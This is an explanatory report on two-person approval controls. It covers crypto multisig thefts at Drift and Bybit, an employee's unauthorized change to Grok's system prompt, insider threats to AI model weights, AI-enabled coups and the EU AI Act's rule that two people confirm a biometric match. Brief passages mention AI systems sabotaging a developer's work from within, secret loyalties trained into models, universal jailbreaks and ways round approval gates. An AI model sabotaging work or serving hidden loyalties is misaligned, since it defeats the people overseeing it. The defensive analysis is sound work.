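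Under the formula for independent approvers used for KelpDAO, if each member has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker can open a 2-of-5 gate 2.3% of the time and a 3-of-5 gate 0.12% of the time. If a determined attacker has a 20% chance of compromising each member, the 2-of-5 gate fails 26% of the time, which makes it riskier than a single approver. The two are equally risky when each member's chance of being compromised is about 13%. The attackers spent six months cultivating Drift's contributors, so the chance for each member could easily have been higher than 13%.

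Requiring a third signature would have made Drift's gate only slightly less available. If each member is reachable 90% of the time, a 2-of-5 gate cannot open for 0.05% of legitimate requests and a 3-of-5 gate for 0.9%. The attackers would have needed one more approval, though they might have obtained it with the same methods.

Drift has since announced that it will relaunch with a new group of signers, some from other organizations, and will share their identities only with people who need to know them. Keeping their identities private makes it harder for an attacker to decide whom to befriend at a conference, but also harder for users to judge whether the signers are independent. An outside auditor should therefore check their independence.

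### Binding each approval to the exact action

European payment law has a useful model called "dynamic linking". Under Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank must show a customer the amount and the payee of an online payment, and the code that approves the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

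Suppose a customer approves a €200 payment to a plumber. If malicious software then changes the amount to €2,000 or substitutes another account, the code no longer matches and the bank must reject the payment.

Bybit's signatures already met part of this standard, since each was valid only for one exact instruction. The signers just did not know what that instruction was. The EU rule also requires banks to protect the information displayed to the customer, which is the part that failed at Bybit. To cover both parts, an approval system needs to do four things:

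1. Send the complete instruction to a device that the requester and the approval website do not control.
2. Have the device work out the effect of the instruction itself and display it in plain language.
3. Make the approval valid only for that instruction.
4. Accept the approval once, within a short period.

The EU rules let a customer start and approve a payment on the same phone if the bank takes precautions against a compromised phone. This is reasonable for a plumber's bill, but for a wallet holding over $1 billion, or for the last backups of a company's databases, the cost of a second device for each approver is trivial.

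Drift's signatures were also valid only for particular instructions, but in practice they did not expire. The attackers could collect them when convenient and use them together days later. Under Drift's new rules, signers will use dedicated devices, verify the content of each transaction outside the main signing interface and stop using durable nonces. Without durable nonces, signers in different time zones may have to arrange to sign at the same time.

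Independent displays also slow approvals down. An approver may have to compare a recipient's address of 40 or more characters with one from a trusted source, and people in a hurry will probably check only the beginning and end. The device can store a list of known recipients and flag all others, but an attacker will then try to change the list. Someone must also keep the device's software up to date, because a device that can't decode a new kind of transaction may show only a meaningless string of characters. An approver should refuse such a request, however urgent it is. If all the approvers use the same model, one flaw in its software can mislead them all.

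When an instruction changes who has control, the display should show that effect as well as the amount and the payee, with wording such as "this gives another account full power over the wallet". The false instructions at Bybit and Drift were of this kind, so they did not have to mention large sums. An approver who looks only for unusual payments might see an amount of zero and approve.

A correct display does not protect an approver who believes a false explanation for the action. A bookkeeper with a forged invoice can check that the amount and account number match it, approve exactly the payment they intended, and still pay the thief. Likewise, a Drift council member might have seen a correct description of a change in control and believed it was part of a planned change, since the council changed its membership on 27 March. The device cannot check the reason for a request, so the approver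 needs to confirm it with someone through a separate channel. An exact display also does not reveal the purpose of a series of small steps that each look harmless.

### A time lock with a right to cancel

A time lock gives other people a chance to notice what the approvers missed and cancel the action before it runs. The analysis company TRM Labs blamed the theft on the combination of deceived signers and the change to a council without a time lock, which "eliminated the protocol's last line of defense" (quoted in The Hacker News' *Drift Loses $285 Million*, 2026). Range likewise reports that the membership change on 27 March removed an earlier delay. Drift's updates describe the time locks it is adding but do not mention an earlier one.

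A 24-hour lock would have given the three other council members a good chance to stop the takeover, because a lock only has to last longer than it takes to notice a suspicious action, decide what to do and cancel it. According to Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026), the exchange paused at 18:31:47 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the attackers took control. But large sums had been leaving the exchange by then, and an action waiting in a queue is much harder to notice. The lock therefore needs an alert that describes the pending action, and someone on duty to read it.

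At Bybit, a time lock on changes to the wallet's control would have made the theft harder to hide. The attackers could have left the altered code on Safe's website for another day, with a greater risk that someone would find it, or removed it, in which case anyone who looked at the pending transaction might have seen what it did.

Delaying the money after it has left is much less effective. Until late July, the bridge Wormhole held two transfers of assets stolen from Drift. They were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of the loss, at the values in Drift's list of stolen assets. Most of the rest was in the attackers' own wallets, where Drift could watch it but not retrieve it.

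An exchange's customers expect to withdraw money quickly, so it makes sense to delay only very large transfers and changes to the rules, the software or the list of approvers. Few of these are urgent. The main exception is a security repair. If the exchange publishes a repair a day before it takes effect, thieves can study it to find the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. The exchange can avoid this by allowing an immediate pause and then making the repair while no money can move.

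The right to cancel can also be used to block legitimate changes. If any one council member can cancel, a single insider can block every change. If cancelling takes two members, attackers who control two of the five can cancel an attempt to remove them. The honest members can still cancel the attackers' requests, so nobody loses money, but neither side can make changes. One solution is to let three of the five remove members, and to ignore cancellations from the members they are removing.

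A time lock is also useless if the attackers can switch it off first. Any request to shorten or remove the delay should wait for the full existing delay, even when the company is replacing the whole council. If Range is right about the earlier delay at Drift, the company removed it during a planned change five days before the theft.

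## Who may change or copy an AI model inside its developer

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer adds to every conversation and that users normally don't see. Anyone who can edit this prompt can change the chatbot's answers for all its users without retraining the model. Employees may also be able to copy the trained model or alter its training code, and requiring approval for prompt changes doesn't prevent either.

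### The changes to Grok's prompt

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had investigated and reversed the change by the time it published the statement the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company admitted that the employee had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but it did not name the employee or explain how they did it.

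A similar incident occurred in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

A second reviewer might have caught the May change if the first approved it without reading it. But if the employee could put a new prompt into service directly, requiring more reviewers would not have helped, because none of them would have seen the change. To prevent that, the servers that run Grok would have to reject any prompt without valid signatures from its author and a reviewer.

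xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

Outsiders can check only the first promise. Newsday quoted instructions that were already on GitHub on the day of the statement, including "You are extremely skeptical", so xAI at least began to keep that promise. However, the public copy shows only what xAI uploads. An employee who bypasses review could change the live prompt without changing the published one, and users would have no direct way to tell. An outside auditor with access to the servers could compare the two automatically.

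The other two measures are self-reported. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* quotes the promise that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes that xAI did not specify the checks. A monitoring team is a sensible precaution against a change made at three in the morning. It would probably be less effective against a subtle change than against one like May's, which made Grok behave so oddly that users noticed it themselves.

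### Copying the model itself

A developer can't recall a copy of the model the way it can reverse a bad prompt. The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Someone who steals the file can run the model on their own computers, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

Those safeguards are often programs separate from the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have the weights of Mythos 5.

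Anthropic has advocated a second approver for access to weights since July 2023. Its *Frontier model security* described a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and employees must ask a coworker for access, with a business reason and a time limit. The company recommended this design for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy advanced models, and argued that even small AI companies could adopt it.

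It put a version into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second party authorizes the request when it is made.
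4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

This is dual authorization with the requester as one of the two parties, as in Intune and in a bank's maker-checker procedure. Anthropic says it aims to make it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. It calls the approval peer review, so the second party may well be a close colleague who knows the work but would find it awkward to refuse.

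### Getting at the weights through code

The programs that train a model and answer customers' requests must load its weights, so an employee who can change one of these programs might make it copy the weights elsewhere without requesting access to them. A developer that requires approval for access to the weights therefore also needs to require approval for changes to these programs.

Anthropic reported that it required additional reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, cryptographic signatures on every change, and a designated team for critical parts. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves reviewers time, but the boundary between routine and sensitive changes becomes important because a dishonest employee will try to make a sensitive change look routine.

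Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. These figures are illustrative, and a thief could shorten the time by compressing the weights to a lower precision. Unlike dual authorization, the limit also slows two employees who collude, provided that they can't raise it. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and hoped eventually to set it low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

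Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, which implies that some ways around the controls existed when ASL-3 took effect. Outside auditors had examined the controls' initial design, and Anthropic held several security certifications. But the report does not include an auditor's findings on whether anyone could get around two-party control, so the claims about its effectiveness are self-reported.

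### The insiders whom ASL-3 excluded

The ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and what Anthropic called basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", who have permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

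Anthropic did not claim that its ASL-3 standard would protect model weights from any employee who could file a request at the two-party gate. A basic insider can't file one, so the second approver is there mainly to stop a thief using an eligible employee's account or a dishonest eligible employee. The standard covered most such thieves. Two-party control probably hinders the dishonest employee too, even though the standard didn't cover that case.

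Anthropic gave two reasons, which are still in the changelog of its current policy. The first concerned one threat that ASL-3 addresses, a model that helps people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that relatively few employees could steal the weights. The second reason concerned the other threat, AI systems sabotaging the company's work from within, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

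The first reason is weaker than it looks because it leaves out how much harder theft is to repair than a jailbreak. One employee who publishes the weights could give everyone an unguarded model at once, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. By contrast, Anthropic expected to reinforce its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. It may still be right that theft by an employee is less likely.

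### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop at each.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
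| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

Two-party access can help against a stolen password at any level, but it is hard to do without at SL3, where the attacker may already have a valid account. ASL-3 covered organized criminals but excluded insiders with access, so its insider requirements were weaker than SL3's. From SL4 upwards, two-party access becomes less reliable because an intelligence agency may have the time and money to recruit or coerce two employees. Developers then have a greater need for controls that do not depend on anyone's honesty, such as the limit on outgoing data.

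Other developers have described similar rules. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it required multiple parties to approve access to storage holding its research models' weights. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a security level at which people outside the core research team could not access the weights alone, with exceptions for business needs. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, which have since revised their safety frameworks. DeepMind also intended its security levels for increasingly capable models, so the framework does not show that the company had imposed this restriction.

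### What Anthropic's 2026 policy asks

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company now uses safety levels only to describe its present protections, because it found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 does not name two-party authorization. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", and leaves the details to its risk reports. The February 2026 risk report covers the security of model weights in an appendix of about two pages.

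The policy goes much further on insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and strong controls or monitoring to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing it.

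Anthropic does not commit to this recommendation unconditionally, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others moved ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. It does promise to delay development or deployment if it is clearly in the lead with such a model and can't yet make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems will reach this level of automation as soon as early 2027, so what restrains the chief executive may soon matter in practice.

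The company's plan for insider threats relies mainly on surveillance. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems. This would cover far more activity than a gate can, since researchers make too many small changes for a second person to approve each one. But it detects such behavior only after it happens, and somebody has to act on the alerts. If that person reports to the executive under suspicion, the executive may be able to close the case.

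Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might otherwise alter a model after training to sabotage its work or make it serve their own ends. While developing the prototype, the company began signing its internal traffic between models and users' requests, which exposed one rare and harmless glitch. The check should reveal a substituted model, but not a flaw that an insider had introduced during training, because the approved weights would already contain it.

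Two-party control of a model's weights does not stop people inside a company, or close to it, from misusing the model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key for using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

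### The executive as insider

This matters most for the people in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power over a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do the same work, a leader who controlled them would need far fewer people.

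"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three sources of danger. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey them. Someone could train an AI system to have a secret loyalty, which later systems might inherit if it helped to build them. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as planning, persuasion or hacking. The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and on rivals and governments lacking comparable systems. Both conditions are uncertain, but once they were met, a company would find it hard to add restraints on its leaders.

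Two-party control of model weights does little to stop a chief executive from misusing the company's own model. The executive has no need to steal a model that the company already runs, and can ask staff to set up a version with fewer restrictions. Gates matter more on training data and code, where someone would insert a secret loyalty, and on internal use of models without the usual safeguards.

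Even at those gates, a quorum of employees is a weak check on the person who can promote or dismiss them all. Choosing an approver from another department, as a bank can, doesn't remove the problem, because every department in a company ultimately answers to the chief executive. The executive may also be able to choose whom to ask. Suppose ten employees can approve a change, and each would independently agree to an improper request with a probability of 20%. If one approval is enough and the executive can ask them in turn, the chance of getting it is 89%. Requiring two approvals reduces the chance to 62%. Also requiring approval from an outsider, who has the same 20% chance of agreeing, reduces it to about 12%.

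The numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the employees' resistance, because employees would hardly decide independently if the executive had just dismissed the first one to refuse. An executive who can change the list of approvers does not need to persuade anyone already on it. An attacker with a Global Administrator's account can change that list in Intune.

A quorum of employees still has some value, because it creates witnesses. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient for reports and promises to protect people who make them. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who implements the policy, must go to at least one board member. The policy does not require this for reports about the chief executive, who has more power over the people receiving them.

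Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance could read its full risk reports. Since July, it has required this for only 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that as it grows, some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control. This is a reasonable precaution against theft, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the company's leaders misuse the models.

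### Outside approvers and outside auditors

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether the company's plans for developing and deploying models are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. The board and the trust must also approve a report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This requires approval from people outside the chief executive's staff, but it applies to the company's overall assessment of risk and would not stop an executive from quietly changing a training run.

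Anthropic also uses outside reviewers, who can criticize but not veto. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February risk report that deals with automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low. METR, which saw non-public material, maintains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. The review is good evidence that an outsider with access can find problems and publish them, but it did not test who could copy or alter the models.

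Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report both covers models that have reached the threshold for automated research and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The trust can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewer, which makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

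Two developments in the autumn of 2026 could reduce this reliance. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. Who pays matters because an evaluator who depends on the company for income has some of the same reasons as an employee to stay quiet.

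The other is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether xAI's servers reject a prompt that nobody has reviewed, or whether one Anthropic employee can reach the weights alone. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who examines the controls once a year can't block an executive who tries to bypass them between audits, as an approver could.

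A company could give an outsider that power by setting its servers to require the outsider's signature for a few rare actions, such as moving weights to a new location, removing a model's safeguards for internal use or changing the list of approvers. The outsider would not need a copy of the weights, so this arrangement need not create another place to steal them from. The outsider would need enough access and expertise to understand each request, and a deputy to cover absences.

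## The EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will soon require at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match before an organization acts on it. The rule covers AI that identifies people remotely, for example by searching a database for a face seen on camera. This dual authorization guards mainly against honest mistakes, whereas a bank's maker-checker procedure also has to stop fraud. Two people catch more mistakes than one only if the second forms their own judgment, but the article does not define "separately".

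### What Article 14(5) requires

The rule covers remote biometric identification systems. Suppose a football stadium may lawfully use one to recognize banned fans. A camera at the entrance photographs a man, and the software proposes a match with a banned fan's photo. Before the guards turn him away, two people must compare the photos and agree that they show the same person. The rule doesn't cover a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner, because the phone only checks whether someone is who they claim to be.

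The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires both people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The competence requirement resembles NIST's rule that two qualified people must carry out backup deletions. Authority matters just as much, since a junior guard who can't contradict a supervisor provides little independent confirmation. The system's supplier must build in suitable measures or specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to put in place.

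Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets deployers choose the two people from one organization or several, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. The operator can therefore give the first confirmation, which leaves only one other person to review the match. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Such a log shows that two accounts confirmed the match, but not whether the second person had already seen the first person's answer.

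The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force can't waive the second check without such a law. The exemption can cover some of the most consequential uses, where a false match could lead to an arrest or count against an asylum seeker.

Nobody has to comply with this rule yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for this group of high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment also clarifies the scope of the Act's grace period for existing systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. That grace period may keep some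 systems outside the rule for longer.

### What "separately" has to mean

Suppose the software proposes a false match, and each verifier, judging alone, has a 20% chance of confirming it. If they judge independently, there is a 4% chance that both confirm it (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose the second verifier sees the first one's answer, copies it with probability s, and otherwise judges independently. The chance that both confirm it is then 0.2 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.2).

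| How often the second verifier copies the first | Chance that both confirm a false match |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| Half the time | 12% |
| Nine times out of ten | 18.4% |
| Always | 20% |

A second verifier who works independently stops four-fifths of the false matches that the first lets through, but one who copies the first verifier's answer nine times out of ten stops less than a tenth of them.

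Hiding the first verifier's answer from the second does not make them fully independent, because both still know that the software has proposed a match. Both may therefore be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. If both see "98% match" on their screens, they may make the same mistake without communicating, so the displayed score is a possible source of common-cause failure. Article 14(4) requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but people who know about a bias can still have it.

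Some false matches are also hard for any verifier to spot. Suppose that one in ten false matches involves a close lookalike, and that each verifier wrongly confirms 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A single verifier then lets through 17% of false matches. Two verifiers who never see each other's answers let through 7.3%, well above the 2.9% given by squaring 17%, and nearly nine in ten of those errors involve lookalikes. Searching a large database makes lookalikes more common, because the software returns the people who most resemble the image.

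### Four experts and one wrong fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI an image of it. An FBI examiner searched a database covering more than 47 million people and, on 19 March, identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit reviewed it and agreed. A fourth expert, chosen by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court, later agreed too.

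All four were wrong. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield left detention the next day.

*Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces the error partly to a real resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. The first examiner had charted 15 points of agreement between Mayfield's print and the blurred one. Other examiners later used ten of those points to identify Daoud, but the other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that the FBI's examiners had reasoned backward, reading features of Mayfield's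 clear print into the blurred one.

The evidence that the case is an example of automation bias is mixed. An international panel of seven experts thought that the power of the database match had helped to create an expectation that the prints would agree, but the Inspector General found that excessive faith in the search technology had not contributed to the error. The search could mislead even examiners who did not trust it too much, because it selected, from tens of millions of people, one whose print was similar enough to confuse them. A panel member who had served on a certification board for 14 years recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications from those years, all but one involving candidates from computer searches.

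The FBI's verifiers had little protection from the first examiner's opinion. The laboratory verified only positive identifications, so they knew a colleague had already declared a match. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners could choose their own verifiers at the time. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could choose another without any record of the refusal. The unit head said he had never had to resolve such a disagreement since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. He also admitted that his regard for the first two examiners had biased his own review of the Mayfield print.

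Even so, the Inspector General did not find sufficient evidence that the verification procedure caused the error. The formal verifier had left no notes and declined to be interviewed, and colleagues said that he would not have deferred to anyone. The Inspector General also gave weight to the court's expert having made the same mistake without pressure from FBI colleagues. This is a fair point about workplace pressure but weaker evidence about the influence of a known answer, because the expert knew the FBI's conclusion. He said his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he found eight matching points.

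The Spanish police made the most independent check, in Madrid. On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, they reported a negative result for the comparison with Mayfield, but the FBI laboratory did not re-examine its conclusion. The Los Angeles Times (2006) quotes the Inspector General's finding that the laboratory was overconfident in "the skill and superiority of its examiners". The Spanish check did not prevent the arrest because the FBI could act without Spain's agreement.

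The FBI later introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, for cases that depend on a single print. A supervisor chooses the blind verifier from another team and provides unmarked photographs rather than images from the database search. Blind verifiers also receive prints that the first examiner excluded or could not decide on, so they can't assume that somebody has found a match. Examiners told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the original conclusion. That suggests the checks are separate, but measuring how many errors they catch requires prints whose true source is known.

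### Whether second checks catch errors

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes an initial test in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of fingerprints without seeing anyone else's answers. Together they wrongly declared a match only six times. At least 21 other examiners compared each of those six pairs, and none made the same mistake.

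Examiners were much more likely to miss a true match, which they did in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. About seven months later, 72 of them re-examined some of the pairs they had already compared and corrected 70% of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner, working blind, would have caught 81% of them.

Every examiner worked blind, so these figures measure error detection but can't be used to compare blind with non-blind verification. Six false matches are also too few to show how often two examiners would agree on one. Mayfield's case shows that examiners can agree on a false match, at least when they know each other's conclusions.

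Ulery and colleagues also found that when one examiner declared a match and rated the comparison difficult, another agreed only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for easier pairs. Almost all of these matches were correct, and most disagreements were about whether the prints contained enough information for a conclusion. If people verifying faces behave similarly, a deployer that uses blind verification will have to discard many difficult but correct matches.

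*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study that directly compared blind and non-blind verification in real firearms cases, in which experts judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If informed verifiers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. But nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study measured disagreement rather than error detection, and the second examiner may have been wrong in some of the extra disagreements.

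Research on face matching gives good reason to test verifiers before relying on them. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* notes that people's average accuracy in laboratory tests with unfamiliar faces often ranges from 60% to 90%, even with good photos shown side by side. Some people do hardly better than chance. Professional experience does not guarantee skill, and short training courses bring modest improvements or none. If two independent verifiers would each confirm 40% of false matches, both would confirm 16% of them, which is still more than the share let through by a single verifier who would confirm 10%.

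The study found that combining several decisions by the same person improved accuracy. This result measures correct answers rather than compliance, but it does not show how much a second person would add. Two people's mistakes probably vary more than one person's mistakes on different occasions. But if the two discuss the photos before deciding, a confident verifier may talk a more accurate one into a mistake.

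Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with this rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse influenced the second, for example by reading out the dose, which a count of signatures would not show. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

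The observations included too few independent checks to show much about how well independent checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies had not defined independent checking or examined whether nurses did it.

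*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* draws on observations and interviews in children's wards and helps explain why nurses prime each other. The nurses lacked the time and staff for two complete checks, and some saw no point in repeating a check when the patient, drug and dose had not changed. The researchers called the process "performative at best". They studied how nurses complied with the rule, so this evidence does not show how many errors the second nurse caught.

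People can also catch errors without following the checking procedure closely. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of drug administration, participants found or avoided a median of six of eight errors and hazards but performed a median of only one of seven double-checking steps. To know whether its verifiers are useful, a deployer therefore has to measure how many false matches they stop as well as how often they follow the procedure.

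### Honest mistakes and dishonest verifiers

A second verifier who sees the first answer may miss an honest mistake but still deter fraud. Suppose a stadium employee wants to keep a personal enemy out and confirms a match he knows is false. With a second verifier, he has to show a colleague photos of two different men and hope the colleague does not look closely. Even a trusting colleague will probably notice if the men look nothing alike, but the employee has a much better chance of succeeding if he chooses a close lookalike.

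Scurich and Albright argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification because it tends to reinforce errors. Their argument is strong where the only danger is an honest mistake, but it leaves out deterrence. Even a non-blind check forces a dishonest employee to involve somebody else. A blind check deters the same fraud and should catch more mistakes, so it is better where the deployer can run one. Where the alternative is no second check, a non-blind one is still useful as a deterrent.

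Neither kind helps if the two verifiers collude, as a dishonest maker and checker can in a bank. A blind check is also of little use if the first verifier chooses what the second one sees. The employee could crop the photos to hide a scar, or replace the camera image with another picture of the banned fan. Both verifiers should therefore receive the original images directly from the system.

As in Intune, a thief with two verifiers' passwords could supply both confirmations. Ditz and colleagues also warn that bribed or coerced overseers who can alter log files can hide what they did. Under recital 73, a log entry may be enough to show that both checks took place, so neither the verifiers nor the system's operator should be able to edit it.

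Article 14(5) does not protect against a dishonest rejection, because two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it but one person can reject it. A banned fan who bribes one verifier to say that the photos show different men may get into the stadium without the other verifier seeing the photos. This asymmetry makes sense in a law meant to protect people from false matches. But a power station that uses face recognition to keep out a known attacker would need another rule, such as also requiring two people to dismiss a match.

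### What the deployer still has to decide

Unless an exemption applies, the rule will bar a deployer from acting on the software's match alone, or on a match confirmed by only one operator. It will also give a second person a clear legal basis for refusing. The article does not cover cases where one verifier confirms a match and the other rejects it.

A deployer that can keep asking other people will eventually get two confirmations, much as a dishonest maker in a bank can resubmit a rejected request until it reaches an accomplice. The FBI's old procedure had a similar weakness, because a supervisor could replace a verifier who declined to confirm a match. The FBI now records every disagreement in the case file, and a cautious deployer would also treat a rejection as final unless better evidence appears, such as a clearer photo.

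The deployer also decides how separate the checks are. For the stadium, a careful procedure might work as follows:

1. The system chooses two verifiers at random from those on duty and sends each the original photos without the match score.
2. Each verifier records "match", "no match" or "can't tell" before seeing the other's answer.
3. If both record a match, the system tells the guards. Otherwise they take no action, and a supervisor reviews the disagreement later.
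4. The system regularly mixes in pairs of photos that are known to show different people, and records how often each verifier wrongly confirms them.

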